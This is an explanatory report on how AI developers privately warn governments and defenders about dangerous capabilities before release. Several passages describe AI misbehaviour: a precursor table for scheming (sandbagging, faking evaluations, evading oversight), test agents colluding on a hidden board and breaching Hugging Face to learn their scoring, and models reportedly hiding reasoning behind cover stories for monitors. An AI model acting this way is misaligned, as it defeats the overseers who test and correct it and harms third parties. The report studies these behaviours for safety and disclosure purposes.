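# Confidential early warning of dangerous AI capabilities: who is told before release, and how

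## What a confidential capability warning is

A confidential capability warning is a private notice that an unreleased AI model can do something dangerous. The model's developer gives it to a few people who can act on it, before the public learns of the finding. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity defenders because it believed the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic had briefed senior US officials on what the model could do in attack and defence before releasing it to anyone outside the company, according to an Anthropic official in Nextgov's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026).

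The company is the main source for that sequence of events. Its public announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), mentions only "ongoing discussions" with US officials. Company officials told reporters that the briefing came first. Jack Clark, a co-founder, later confirmed under his own name that the Trump administration had received a briefing.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could substantially help cause large-scale harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws unaided or helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Writers use several near-synonyms. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) uses "dual-use", because the skill that lets an attacker find a software flaw also lets a defender find and fix it. The paper takes its definition from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked,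 which covered high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons much easier for non-experts, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

These definitions don't tell a developer exactly when to report. Many of the 66 experts interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues independently complained that they were too vague. As a result, a company that fears liability for silence may report everything and overwhelm the people who read the reports, while a company unsure whether the law protects a given report may send nothing.

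Developers learn what a model can do through evaluations, which are structured tests that score how many of a set of tasks the model solves, such as finding hidden flaws in programs. They can also learn this from live use. Anthropic based its case for Mythos Preview's capabilities on benchmark scores and on flaws the model had found in real software. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it.

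A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer or a law, at which stated duties or safeguards begin to apply. A model below the threshold may have precursor capabilities, which are lesser abilities that tend to appear before the dangerous one. For instance, a model that can exploit a flaw once somebody points it out may be on the way to finding flaws by itself. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) proposed sorting precursors into zones by their distance from a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards, and reporting each precursor as soon as an internal test reveals it. A warning at that stage leaves more time to respond, but the danger is less certain to arrive.

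The restricted audience is the named people or bodies that may receive a warning, or use a model, before others do. Confidential escalation means passing a finding to them under limits on further sharing. The most important government bodies are two institutes that test models before release, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute. Defenders are whoever can reduce the harm, which depends on the danger. For a hacking capability, they include software makers, power companies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber-defence agency. For a biological capability, they include firms that synthesise DNA to order and can screen those orders. Developers also talk to one another, chiefly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon,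 Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes between the three terms in its title, which people often use interchangeably.

| | Timing | Direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing, ahead of harm | Many ways, among developers, researchers and governments | Collective learning and prevention |
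| Incident reporting | After a qualifying event, within a set window | One way, usually from company to authority | Awareness and oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the context | Containing the damage and repairing it |

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model can break into hospital networks. Telling CAISI about the result is information sharing. If a thief later copies the model and uses it to attack a hospital, the notice the developer must legally file is an incident report, and cutting off the thief and restoring the hospital's systems is incident response.

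On the Forum's account, a capability warning is a kind of information sharing, because nothing has gone wrong yet. The brief gives nearly the same example, saying that a developer may choose to tell an agency about "a novel capability" or early results from its own testing. The Forum also argues that near-misses and other precursor events belong in voluntary channels. It reasons that companies will share fewer worries if raising one with colleagues could trigger a legal duty to report, and that if the duty is too broad, serious reports will get lost among trivial ones.

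A capability warning only partly fits the Forum's picture of sharing, which is a continuous exchange among parties who all give and receive information. A specific test result triggers the warning, which goes mostly from the developer outward, and the sender hopes that somebody will act on it soon. In those respects it resembles a report. The law can also require a developer to notify an authority about a model's capabilities before any harm has occurred. Under the EU's AI Act, as Pistillo and Stix describe it, the provider of a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. That notice concerns the class the model falls into and need not describe any particular danger.

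Wider reporting duties would fall on the Forum's own member companies, which is a reason for caution about its preference for voluntary channels. O'Brien and colleagues found several disincentives that keep people from telling the government what they know, and wanted stronger reporting requirements alongside voluntary routes. The disagreement is about whether a developer will volunteer bad news about its own unreleased product. The Forum's distinctions are useful but cannot settle that question.

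### The precedent in software security

Cybersecurity has decades of practice at telling a few people about a danger before telling everyone. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the custom of informing a software maker about a flaw privately and publishing it after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, breaks the process into phases, which run roughly as follows:

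1. A finder discovers a flaw in a piece of software.
2. A reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor in private, or turns to a coordinator if the vendor does not answer or the flaw affects many vendors.
3. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and ranks it against the others awaiting attention.
4. The vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a patch.
5. The parties publish the flaw and the remedy.
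6. The people who run the software install the patch.

Throughout, the participants keep asking what they should do with the knowledge and "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The process ends when they have nothing left to do and nobody else needs to know.

Coordinated disclosure depends on deadlines. Under CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the agency aims for everyone to publish at once, but if a vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, it may publish 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, even if there is no patch. AI is shortening these periods. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently allows 90 days for flaws that the company's models find in other people's software. For flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, the default falls to 30 days for critical and high-severity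 flaws, 45 days for the rest, and seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.

O'Brien and colleagues based their proposal for AI capabilities "loosely" on this custom. The two cases differ because a software flaw is usually in one product, and the maker of that product can remove it. The developer of a model with a dangerous capability can lock the model away or train it to refuse, but cannot repair the weakness it exploits, which lies in other people's software or in the ease of ordering DNA. Sometimes the capability can also help fix the weakness, as when a model that finds software flaws helps to patch them, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is not true of every dangerous capability.

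A confidential capability warning also lacks the leverage of a software vulnerability report. In software, an outsider often finds the flaw and can threaten to tell customers about it unless the developer fixes it by a deadline. When a model is unreleased, its developer is usually the one who finds the dangerous capability, and perhaps nobody else knows about the finding, so no outsider can set a deadline for acting on it.

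When a capability warning does have a deadline, it depends on how soon competitors catch up. Independent discovery already complicates software disclosure, because, in CERT/CC's words, "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too." With AI models, it is close to expected. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware steadily lower the cost of matching an earlier model, so other companies will be able to reproduce one company's capability even if nothing leaks. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it would "not be long" before abilities like those of Mythos Preview spread, and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, told Nextgov that other models typically "aren't far behind". These are forecasts, and Anthropic had an interest in urgency, but it is safer for defenders to plan for a head start of months than of years. Publication after a fix, which normally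 ends a software case, may never happen for a capability.

Even when a dangerous capability consists of ordinary software flaws that can be reported to the software's makers, there can be too many for the old process to handle. Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of flaws its models have found in open-source software listed 37,966 candidate flaws on 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. That ratio somewhat overstates the failure, since patches take time and 3,225 of the reports were sent without an independent check and may include false alarms. But there are plainly too few people to review the findings and fix the confirmed flaws. An early warning gives defenders more time, but how much that helps depends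 on how many of them are free to work.

### Who may pass a warning on

Security teams mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that tell a recipient how far the information may travel. The current version dates from August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the standard that a worldwide association of incident-response teams maintains, defines them:

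- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only. In a meeting, that means the people in the room.
- TLP:AMBER lets recipients pass the information, on a need-to-know basis, within their organisation and to its clients. The variant TLP:AMBER+STRICT stops at the organisation.
- TLP:GREEN lets it circulate within a community, such as a sector or profession, but not through public channels.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

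Anyone who wants to share more widely than the label permits must get explicit permission from the source. The protocol therefore differs from the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they heard but may not reveal who said it.

The labels rely on voluntary cooperation among people who trust one another. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) states that they are not legally binding and do not override freedom-of-information laws, so an agency may still have to release a memo that a developer marked RED if someone requests it. Two of the defaults could also cause problems for someone giving a capability warning. If a speaker in a briefing names no label, listeners should assume CLEAR. If the sender of a GREEN message does not define the community, recipients should assume the cybersecurity community, which is the wrong audience for a warning about pathogens. Pistillo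 and Stix wanted stronger restrictions for the most dangerous findings, and recommended that the government institutes mark the information as controlled or classify it where necessary.

A label can restrict a warning too much or too little. A RED warning to a senior official may be very secure but nearly useless, because the official cannot pass it to the engineers who would have to prepare. A GREEN warning reaches the engineers, but many other people also learn that the capability is possible and roughly who has achieved it. In CERT/CC's experience with embargoes on software flaws, each added party and each added week makes a leak more likely.

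How much harm a leaked warning does depends on whether malicious actors can get access to a model with the capability. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders keep their head start as long as malicious actors either do not know that the capability exists or cannot get access to a model that has it. If the developer guards the model well and no rival is close, a leak does limited damage at first. But this protection weakens over time, because a thief may copy the model, a careless company may publish one like it, or another developer may train an equivalent. By then, the defenders' head start may depend entirely on keeping the capability secret.

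Recipients also have their own interests. Several US agencies both defend networks and break into them, and according to Nextgov, agencies are already known to stockpile ways of exploiting flaws. Agencies use a joint procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether the government should disclose a flaw it knows about or keep it for its own use. CISA exempts the vulnerability reports it collects through its disclosure programme from that process, so a researcher who reports a flaw there need not fear that the government will use the process to withhold it. The exemption does not cover a briefing on what a model can do.

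Anthropic had to relax its confidentiality rules within weeks of the Mythos release. At first it required companies with access to the model to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026), it let them share those findings at their own discretion with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure norms.

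## Deciding that a test result warrants a warning

Before a developer chooses whom to warn, someone inside the company has to decide that a test result warrants a warning. Under OpenAI's published rules, for example, the people who run the evaluations compile their results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group judges the model's capability level and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

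Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared these rules with those of eleven other companies. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding and containing catastrophic risks. The companies report results to different people. Under the Anthropic policy they examined, reports went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared their decisions with the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Amazon, a result above a threshold goes to the executive in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers.

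A finding can stall at any of these steps. Evaluators may miss the capability, because a model often does better after further training for a particular task or with extra tools. Seven of the twelve companies barely address this in their frameworks. The advisory committee may ask for more testing, which makes the result more certain but delays it. OpenAI has a fast track for risks that develop quickly, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it only speeds up the review and doesn't specify how to respond to the danger.

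OpenAI's leadership can also accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, and can decide without the advisory group taking part. Few companies give anyone the job of objecting. Of the twelve assessed, eight scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored 10% or less for naming people who can challenge management.

Even a finding that gets through all of this may never leave the company. The procedures exist to decide whether to release a model, and most companies describe that decision fairly well, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50% on it. But if a company decides against release, the procedure ends without requiring anyone to ask whether a power company or a government should know what the model can do. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded, OpenAI did not commit to alerting anyone if a model reached Critical, its highest capability level.

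### Precursor capabilities

Pistillo and Stix base their zones on strictly defined "but for" precursors, which are simpler abilities without which the dangerous one is impossible. They took the idea from event-tree analysis, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold step by step. Their example is a burglar who wants to empty a vault. The burglar must be able to see or feel the vault and hold tools, then needs good hand-eye coordination and a knowledge of locks, and finally must be able to pick one. The ability to pick locks might be cause for alarm in a way that the ability to hold a tool is not.

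They work through one AI example, scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Underneath everything else are two basic abilities, reasoning about itself and achieving goals. The rest come in roughly this order:

| Distance from the red line | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Farthest | Reason that oversight measures might apply to it, that others can affect it, and how it can influence them |
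| | Reason about which oversight measures others have over it, how its goals differ from theirs, and whether to pursue its goals covertly |
| | Reason that it is less likely to succeed if others discover its goals or abilities, and that it needs to evade or disable their oversight |
| | Achieve goals covertly, lie about its capabilities ("sandbagging"), and fake good behaviour in evaluations |
| | Achieve goals covertly and fake good behaviour even under strong oversight |
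| Nearest | Game evaluations without anyone noticing |

The steps depend on one another. For example, a model cannot reason about undermining other people's oversight until it can reason that other people can affect it. Pistillo and Stix offer the sequence only as an illustration and expect a full version to be a network with several paths.

Developers already had lists of this kind in 2024. For its threshold on autonomy, Anthropic named simpler abilities such as accumulating resources, copying itself and deceiving humans. OpenAI's list partly overlapped with Anthropic's. Pistillo and Stix objected that such lists covered only some of the steps, ranked levels of ability without showing which ones led to which, and differed from company to company. They wanted the developers to agree on one map of the steps, so that a report from one company would mean the same as a report from another.

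They argue for sharing a precursor as soon as a test reveals it, because existing arrangements provided information too late to act on. None of the voluntary international codes they reviewed required developers to report capabilities before release. Test results could even be published after release. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but didn't publish its system card, which describes the model's test results, until August. Earlier notice would give researchers time to study the risk and build safeguards, and let outsiders check whether a company had judged its own thresholds correctly.

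They also cite rules from other industries. Applicants for an American nuclear plant licence must state the plant's maximum power level, and laser manufacturers must state the beam's maximum power in the manual. These rules concern a measured property of a finished product, whereas a precursor is a clue to a capability that may not arrive. The rules therefore support telling a regulator before a product goes on sale, but give little support for telling one at the first sign of a trend.

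The strict definition also limits what a developer can learn from finding a precursor. If the precursor is necessary, a model without it cannot have the dangerous capability. Finding it is less informative, because the probability that the model has the capability rises only to the share of models with the capability divided by the share with the precursor. If one model in ten has the capability and half of all models have the precursor, finding the precursor raises the probability from 10% to 20%. If nine in ten have the precursor, the probability rises only to 11%. A developer that reported the abilities in the top row of the table might therefore report nearly every model it built. The later steps are much stronger evidence but leave less time, so somebody still has to choose the step at which reporting begins.

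One objection to early sharing is that news of one company's results could spur its rivals to race. Shevlane and colleagues raised this concern in 2023 and suggested holding back the details until deployment. Pistillo and Stix, who cite them, reply that a neutral government institute could receive the information and keep it confidential. That works if the institute doesn't leak and developers trust it.

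### What developers have promised

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded all twelve frameworks that companies had published after pledging to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The researchers took each framework at face value, and marked a company down for writing that it "may" do something rather than that it "will".

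Two of the criteria relate to warnings. One is whether a framework sets out what the company will share with other developers and governments. The other is whether the company will share its evaluation results with the people concerned, including by telling the authorities promptly when a model crosses a threshold.

| Company | Sharing with peers and governments | Sharing evaluation results |
|---|---|---|
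| Anthropic | 90% | 90% |
| G42 | 90% | 25% |
| Amazon | 75% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 50% |
| Cohere | 25% | 50% |
| Meta | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 75% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's two scores differ so much because its promises were mostly about publication. It promised to tell the public about test results when it released a major model. It mentioned the government and the Frontier Model Forum only as sources of advice and did not specify anything it would tell them. Anthropic promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level, and to share worrying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities with the government institutes and the Forum. But it was still unclear when Anthropic would send the notification,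 a gap Pistillo and Stix had noticed in an earlier version of the promise.

Several companies chose conditional wording. Google DeepMind said it was "aiming" to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reached one of its critical levels and also posed a material risk to public safety. In February 2025, xAI wrote that on learning of an imminent threat of serious harm it would notify law enforcement "immediately". By August, it had changed the passage to "If we determine it is warranted, we may notify". xAI can still act as it would have under the earlier wording, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept its word.

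One reason for such caution is that nobody yet knows which precautions work best. Another is that breaking a firm promise can be expensive. A California law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Because developers write these frameworks themselves, the fines give them a reason to promise less.

The scores should be interpreted with care. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose, and G42 is one of the two leaders in the first column. Microsoft earned its 75% partly because it appeared to share details of its safeguards with the Frontier Model Forum, yet it received 10% for sharing with peers. The criterion on peers and governments makes up only about 0.4% of the total grade, so Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly equal overall scores (34% and 33%) despite a large difference on the point that matters most here.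 All of the scores measure written promises, which a company can exceed or ignore.

The two companies with the highest overall scores have since changed the rules that were scored. Anthropic's 90% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 it replaced that version with one that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it explained why at length. OpenAI set out to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach in July, according to an Axios report of August 2026, and by November it was describing new requirements that could slow its releases.

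### How certain a developer needs to be

No test is perfectly reliable, so a developer has to decide how much doubt to tolerate before it warns anyone. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose that 10% of new models have some dangerous capability, and that a test flags 80% of the models that have it and 15% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 80 of the 100 that have the capability and 135 of the 900 that don't. The probability that a flagged model has the capability is therefore 80/215, or 37%. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the model, the probability rises to 76%.

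Suppose a warning does harm C through delay, leaks and lost credibility, whether or not the capability is real, and prevents harm B if it is real. The warning is worth sending when the probability that the capability is real, multiplied by B, is greater than C.

| Evidence | Probability of the capability | Warn if B is more than |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% | 10C |
| One test, no flag | 2.5% | 39C |
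| One flag | 37% | 2.7C |
| One flag, then a test with no flag | 12% | 8.2C |
| Two flags | 76% | 1.3C |

A single flag is therefore enough to justify a warning when the harm averted is at least about 2.7 times the burden of the warning, even though the flag is probably wrong. For a capability that could shut down hospitals, the harm averted could easily be hundreds of times the burden.

It may still be better to run the second test before deciding. Of the 215 flagged models, the second test would flag about 84 again, including 64 of the 80 that are really dangerous. Running it first would therefore avoid about 131 warnings but miss 16 dangerous models. If the test took no time, this would be better than warning at once unless B were more than about 8.2C. But time usually matters. If half the benefit of a warning were lost while the second test ran, warning at once would be better whenever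 B was more than about 2.7C, which is also the threshold for a single flag to justify a warning at all.

The calculation depends on the two tests being independent, which they often won't be. A second test by the same team may miss the same things as the first. A model that behaves differently when tested could defeat both, and xAI acknowledges in its framework that a system may do this if it can recognise the test environment. If such behaviour cut the share of dangerous models that the test catches from 80% to 40%, the chance that a model that passed is dangerous would rise from 2.5% to 7%.

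The developer bears most of the cost, C, while most of the benefit, B, goes to hospitals, banks and others who never hear about the decision. A company that counted just a tenth of B would warn after one flag only if B were more than about 27C. This is the best argument against leaving the decision entirely to the developer. Outsiders also can't easily check the company's calculations. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies published estimates of how likely or severe its risk scenarios were.

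### Two cases from 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It paused the parts of its internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later, it began giving selected customers access.

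OpenAI acted as if a single flag were enough to justify a warning. It disclosed the danger and tightened its controls while still uncertain, 25 days before it settled the classification. It also did more than it had promised, since the framework that Stelling and colleagues graded did not commit it to alerting anyone at that point. This is some evidence against judging companies by their documents alone.

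But "cannot rule out" is a poor way to convey a risk, because it could describe a probability of 5% or 70%, and a hospital deciding whether to spend its weekend preparing would want to know which. In the example above, the phrase would apply even to a model that had passed its test, since there was still a 2.5% chance that it had the capability. The announcement was also public, so attackers learned of the possible capability at the same time as defenders. That did limited damage as long as OpenAI kept the model out of the attackers' reach.

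The other case involved no warning. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that the intruders had probably been its own AI agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability, and moved to contain them. It published its findings in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

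METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its own investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes the aim as cheating on the evaluation, but according to METR, the attack seemed mainly directed at finding out how the test was scored, and less at stealing the answers.

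In this case the victim knew of the attack before the developer knew it was responsible. The calculation above could not have helped, because it applies only to tests that reveal a dangerous capability without using it on anyone, and this test did harm before anything was flagged. A developer therefore needs to look for precursors while a test is running, as well as in the final score. Secret messages between agents that are supposed to be isolated would be a good candidate. If monitors catch them early enough, the developer can stop the test and has something to report.

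The breach may also change what a developer risks by staying silent. *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 and called the company a "public nuisance". If courts make developers pay for harm caused by their unreleased models, more of B becomes the developer's own concern, and a self-interested company would warn sooner. However, the prospect of a lawsuit could also make its lawyers reluctant to put an uncertain finding in writing.

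### Staff who warn outside the company

If a company does not act on a finding, people who know about it may disclose it outside the company. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the unreleased models were far more capable than the public ones and were difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some of the models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the humans monitoring them.

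Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson cited a recent model whose training Anthropic had delayed to improve security. Neither spokesperson, as Mills reports their replies, disputed the description of the models. Anthropic's reply is an argument against the internal-only option, and the Hugging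 Face breach, which Mills attributes to unreleased models, supports it.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and some of what they said matches what senior people have said openly. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads work on making models behave as intended, wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". But the sources are unnamed, and the report identifies no model, test or score behind the claims about control. Other outlets, including Farrell, repeated the story without confirming it independently. The report is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weaker evidence about what the models can do.

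The employees' statement is of little use to defenders as a capability warning. A hospital's security team that reads it would learn that something may be wrong, but not what to patch. It did draw a response from Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", IBTimes UK reported. Staff might disclose more in a private hearing than to a newspaper, because they could describe particular results without publishing them. A former OpenAI safety employee has gone further in public, calling the company's safety culture inherently broken and urging Silicon Valley to rely on safety experts from aviation and nuclear engineering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

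The protection such staff have depends partly on their employer. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on encouraging employees to speak up, giving Anthropic and G42 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, OpenAI 25%, and the other seven 10% or less. Anthropic's policy let staff report violations anonymously, promised to protect them from retaliation, and ruled out contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI had a procedure for raising concerns, but its framework didn't guarantee anonymity or freedom from retaliation. These channels also deal mainly with breaches of the company's own policy. If that policy doesn't require the company to warn anyone, an employee who discovers that it gave no warning has no breach to report.

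California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees who report that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. An evaluator who takes a test result to a news outlet such as Axios would have to rely on other protections. The law also requires the larger developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

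## Proposals for routing a warning to the right people

Once someone decides that a finding should be shared outside the company, it has to reach people who can act on it. The three main published designs for this, two from 2024 and one from July 2026, differ on who should receive a warning and how much it should contain.

An invented example illustrates the differences. A developer testing an unreleased general-purpose model recruits 40 people with no laboratory training and asks them to attempt one difficult step in handling a dangerous virus, using a harmless substitute. Written instructions explain the step badly, and most scientists learn it from a supervisor. Three of the 20 people who have only the internet succeed, compared with 12 of the 20 who can also ask the model. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The developer expects a rival to have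 a similar model within a year.

A novice who gets past this step is still far from having a weapon. But health officials might want to prepare, the rival might want to test its own model, and companies that make DNA to order might want to screen their customers more carefully. Each additional recipient also increases the chance that the finding will leak.

### A central coordinator

The most detailed design is the coordinated disclosure system of O’Brien and colleagues. Finders report the capabilities they discover to a coordinator, or clearinghouse, which assesses the reports and passes the important ones to defenders who can respond.

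Anyone who tests a model can be a finder, including the developer's own staff, its contractors, government evaluators and independent researchers. Ideally, developers would have a legal duty to report. If a contractor ran the virus test and the developer didn't report the result, the contractor could report it directly to the coordinator through a whistleblowing channel staffed by people who understand AI. The government already has hotlines for reporting incidents, but AI experts don't normally answer them.

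A report would contain:

- the names of the developer and the model, and a label showing how sensitive the information is
- every dangerous-capability test from training onwards, with its results and scale
- the safeguards in place or planned, including the plan for responding to an incident
- the amount of computing power that went into training, the chips, and their location.

It would leave out the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning methods, because thieves and competitors would want them. In the example, the coordinator would learn that successes rose from three to 12, but not how the developer had made the model so good at teaching. O'Brien and colleagues wanted penalties for false or missing reports, and a reporting deadline, though they did not choose one. As precedents, they cited cybersecurity rules that give operators of critical infrastructure 72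 hours to report an incident and federal agencies one hour.

The coordinator would first check that the company had put the result in the right category, so that a biology finding went to biology agencies. It would then decide how urgent the report was. For software flaws, CISA sorts reports into four levels of response (Track, Track*, Attend and Act) based on factors such as how easily an attacker could automate the exploit and how it would affect public well-being. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a similar scheme for capabilities. They warned that everyone would need to agree roughly on what the labels meant, since one official might take "high" to mean ten expected deaths and another 1,000 or more.

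The virus finding would be hard to rank in this way because expected deaths depend on how many people want to make a weapon and can manage all the other steps, and the trial measured neither. The comparison with earlier models also matters, because if the developer's last model had helped ten people succeed and the one before it seven, no single result would have looked alarming. Several of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed worried about such small gains adding up, and thought the government would eventually need to monitor models continuously.

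After ranking the report, the coordinator would send it to a working group of agencies, companies and outside organisations. There would be one group for each kind of danger, with a lead agency:

| Danger | Proposed lead |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
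| Hacking | CISA |
| Deception and political manipulation | CISA |
| Models acting autonomously | The coordinator's own staff |

The whole group would receive the report at once, so each agency would know who else was working on it. For biology, the members would include the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and BARDA, the agency that develops medical countermeasures such as vaccines. If hundreds of lives were at risk, the group would notify the president and the National Security Council.

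O'Brien and colleagues described a scenario in which academic testers discover before release that a tool for designing viruses is dangerous, and similar tools are expected to be widely available within six to 12 months. The lead agency confirms the finding in a military laboratory, while the CDC and others work out which pathogens the tool could produce. Officials ask the developer to restrict the tool to people affiliated with an institution who have a good reason to use it. DNA companies learn to recognise dangerous sequences that don't resemble known ones, and BARDA explores using the tool to design vaccines.

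Some of these responses would suit the hypothetical finding. A laboratory could repeat the trial with new volunteers, and the developer could train the model to refuse such questions. But better DNA screening would not stop the model from teaching a manual skill. The scenario also names both the Defense Department and Health and Human Services as lead, so who is in charge is unclear and should be settled before an emergency.

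In a second scenario, which ends better, a developer finds midway through training that its model can carry out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Agencies use the model to find the weaknesses and have them patched, and a year later an adversary's equivalent model achieves almost nothing. Later experience suggests this is optimistic, because Anthropic knows of no patch for most of the open-source flaws it has reported.

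### The Bureau of Industry and Security

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a coordinator with technical skill, good relationships with companies and agencies, independence, and very strong security. They considered four government bodies for the role and thought none was the obvious choice. CISA had experience sharing threat information with private companies. The Department of Energy had classified facilities for testing AI. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, had technical expertise, and companies might speak more freely to it because its parent agency, NIST, is not a regulator. The fourth body was the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls.

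Later that month, three members of the same team chose BIS in a memo to Congress, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security and Public Safety* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024). They proposed a new office there with 15 staff and a budget of $8 million a year. BIS was already receiving reports on dangerous capabilities under President Biden's executive order. It also knew about AI chips and had relationships with the companies that rent out computing power.

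However, nobody had told BIS to coordinate a response, and it passed little of the information to other agencies. The legal basis for the reports was also weak. The Biden administration had relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that earlier governments had used only for limited surveys of the defence industry. Kraprayoon and colleagues therefore wanted Congress to create the office and require the reports by law. Seven months later, President Trump rescinded the Biden order, ending the reporting system that had been one of the main reasons for choosing BIS.

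The duty to report would have applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold that officials could change. This would probably cover a leading general-purpose model like the one in the example, but it could miss a specialised biology tool like the one in the virus-design scenario. The Biden order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10<sup>23</sup> operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

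Both proposals suggested an independent coordinator if the government did not create an office, perhaps at Carnegie Mellon University, the home of CERT/CC. Such a coordinator could start without legislation and might hire more easily. O'Brien and colleagues still preferred a government office because it would hold national security information.

### Different information for different recipients

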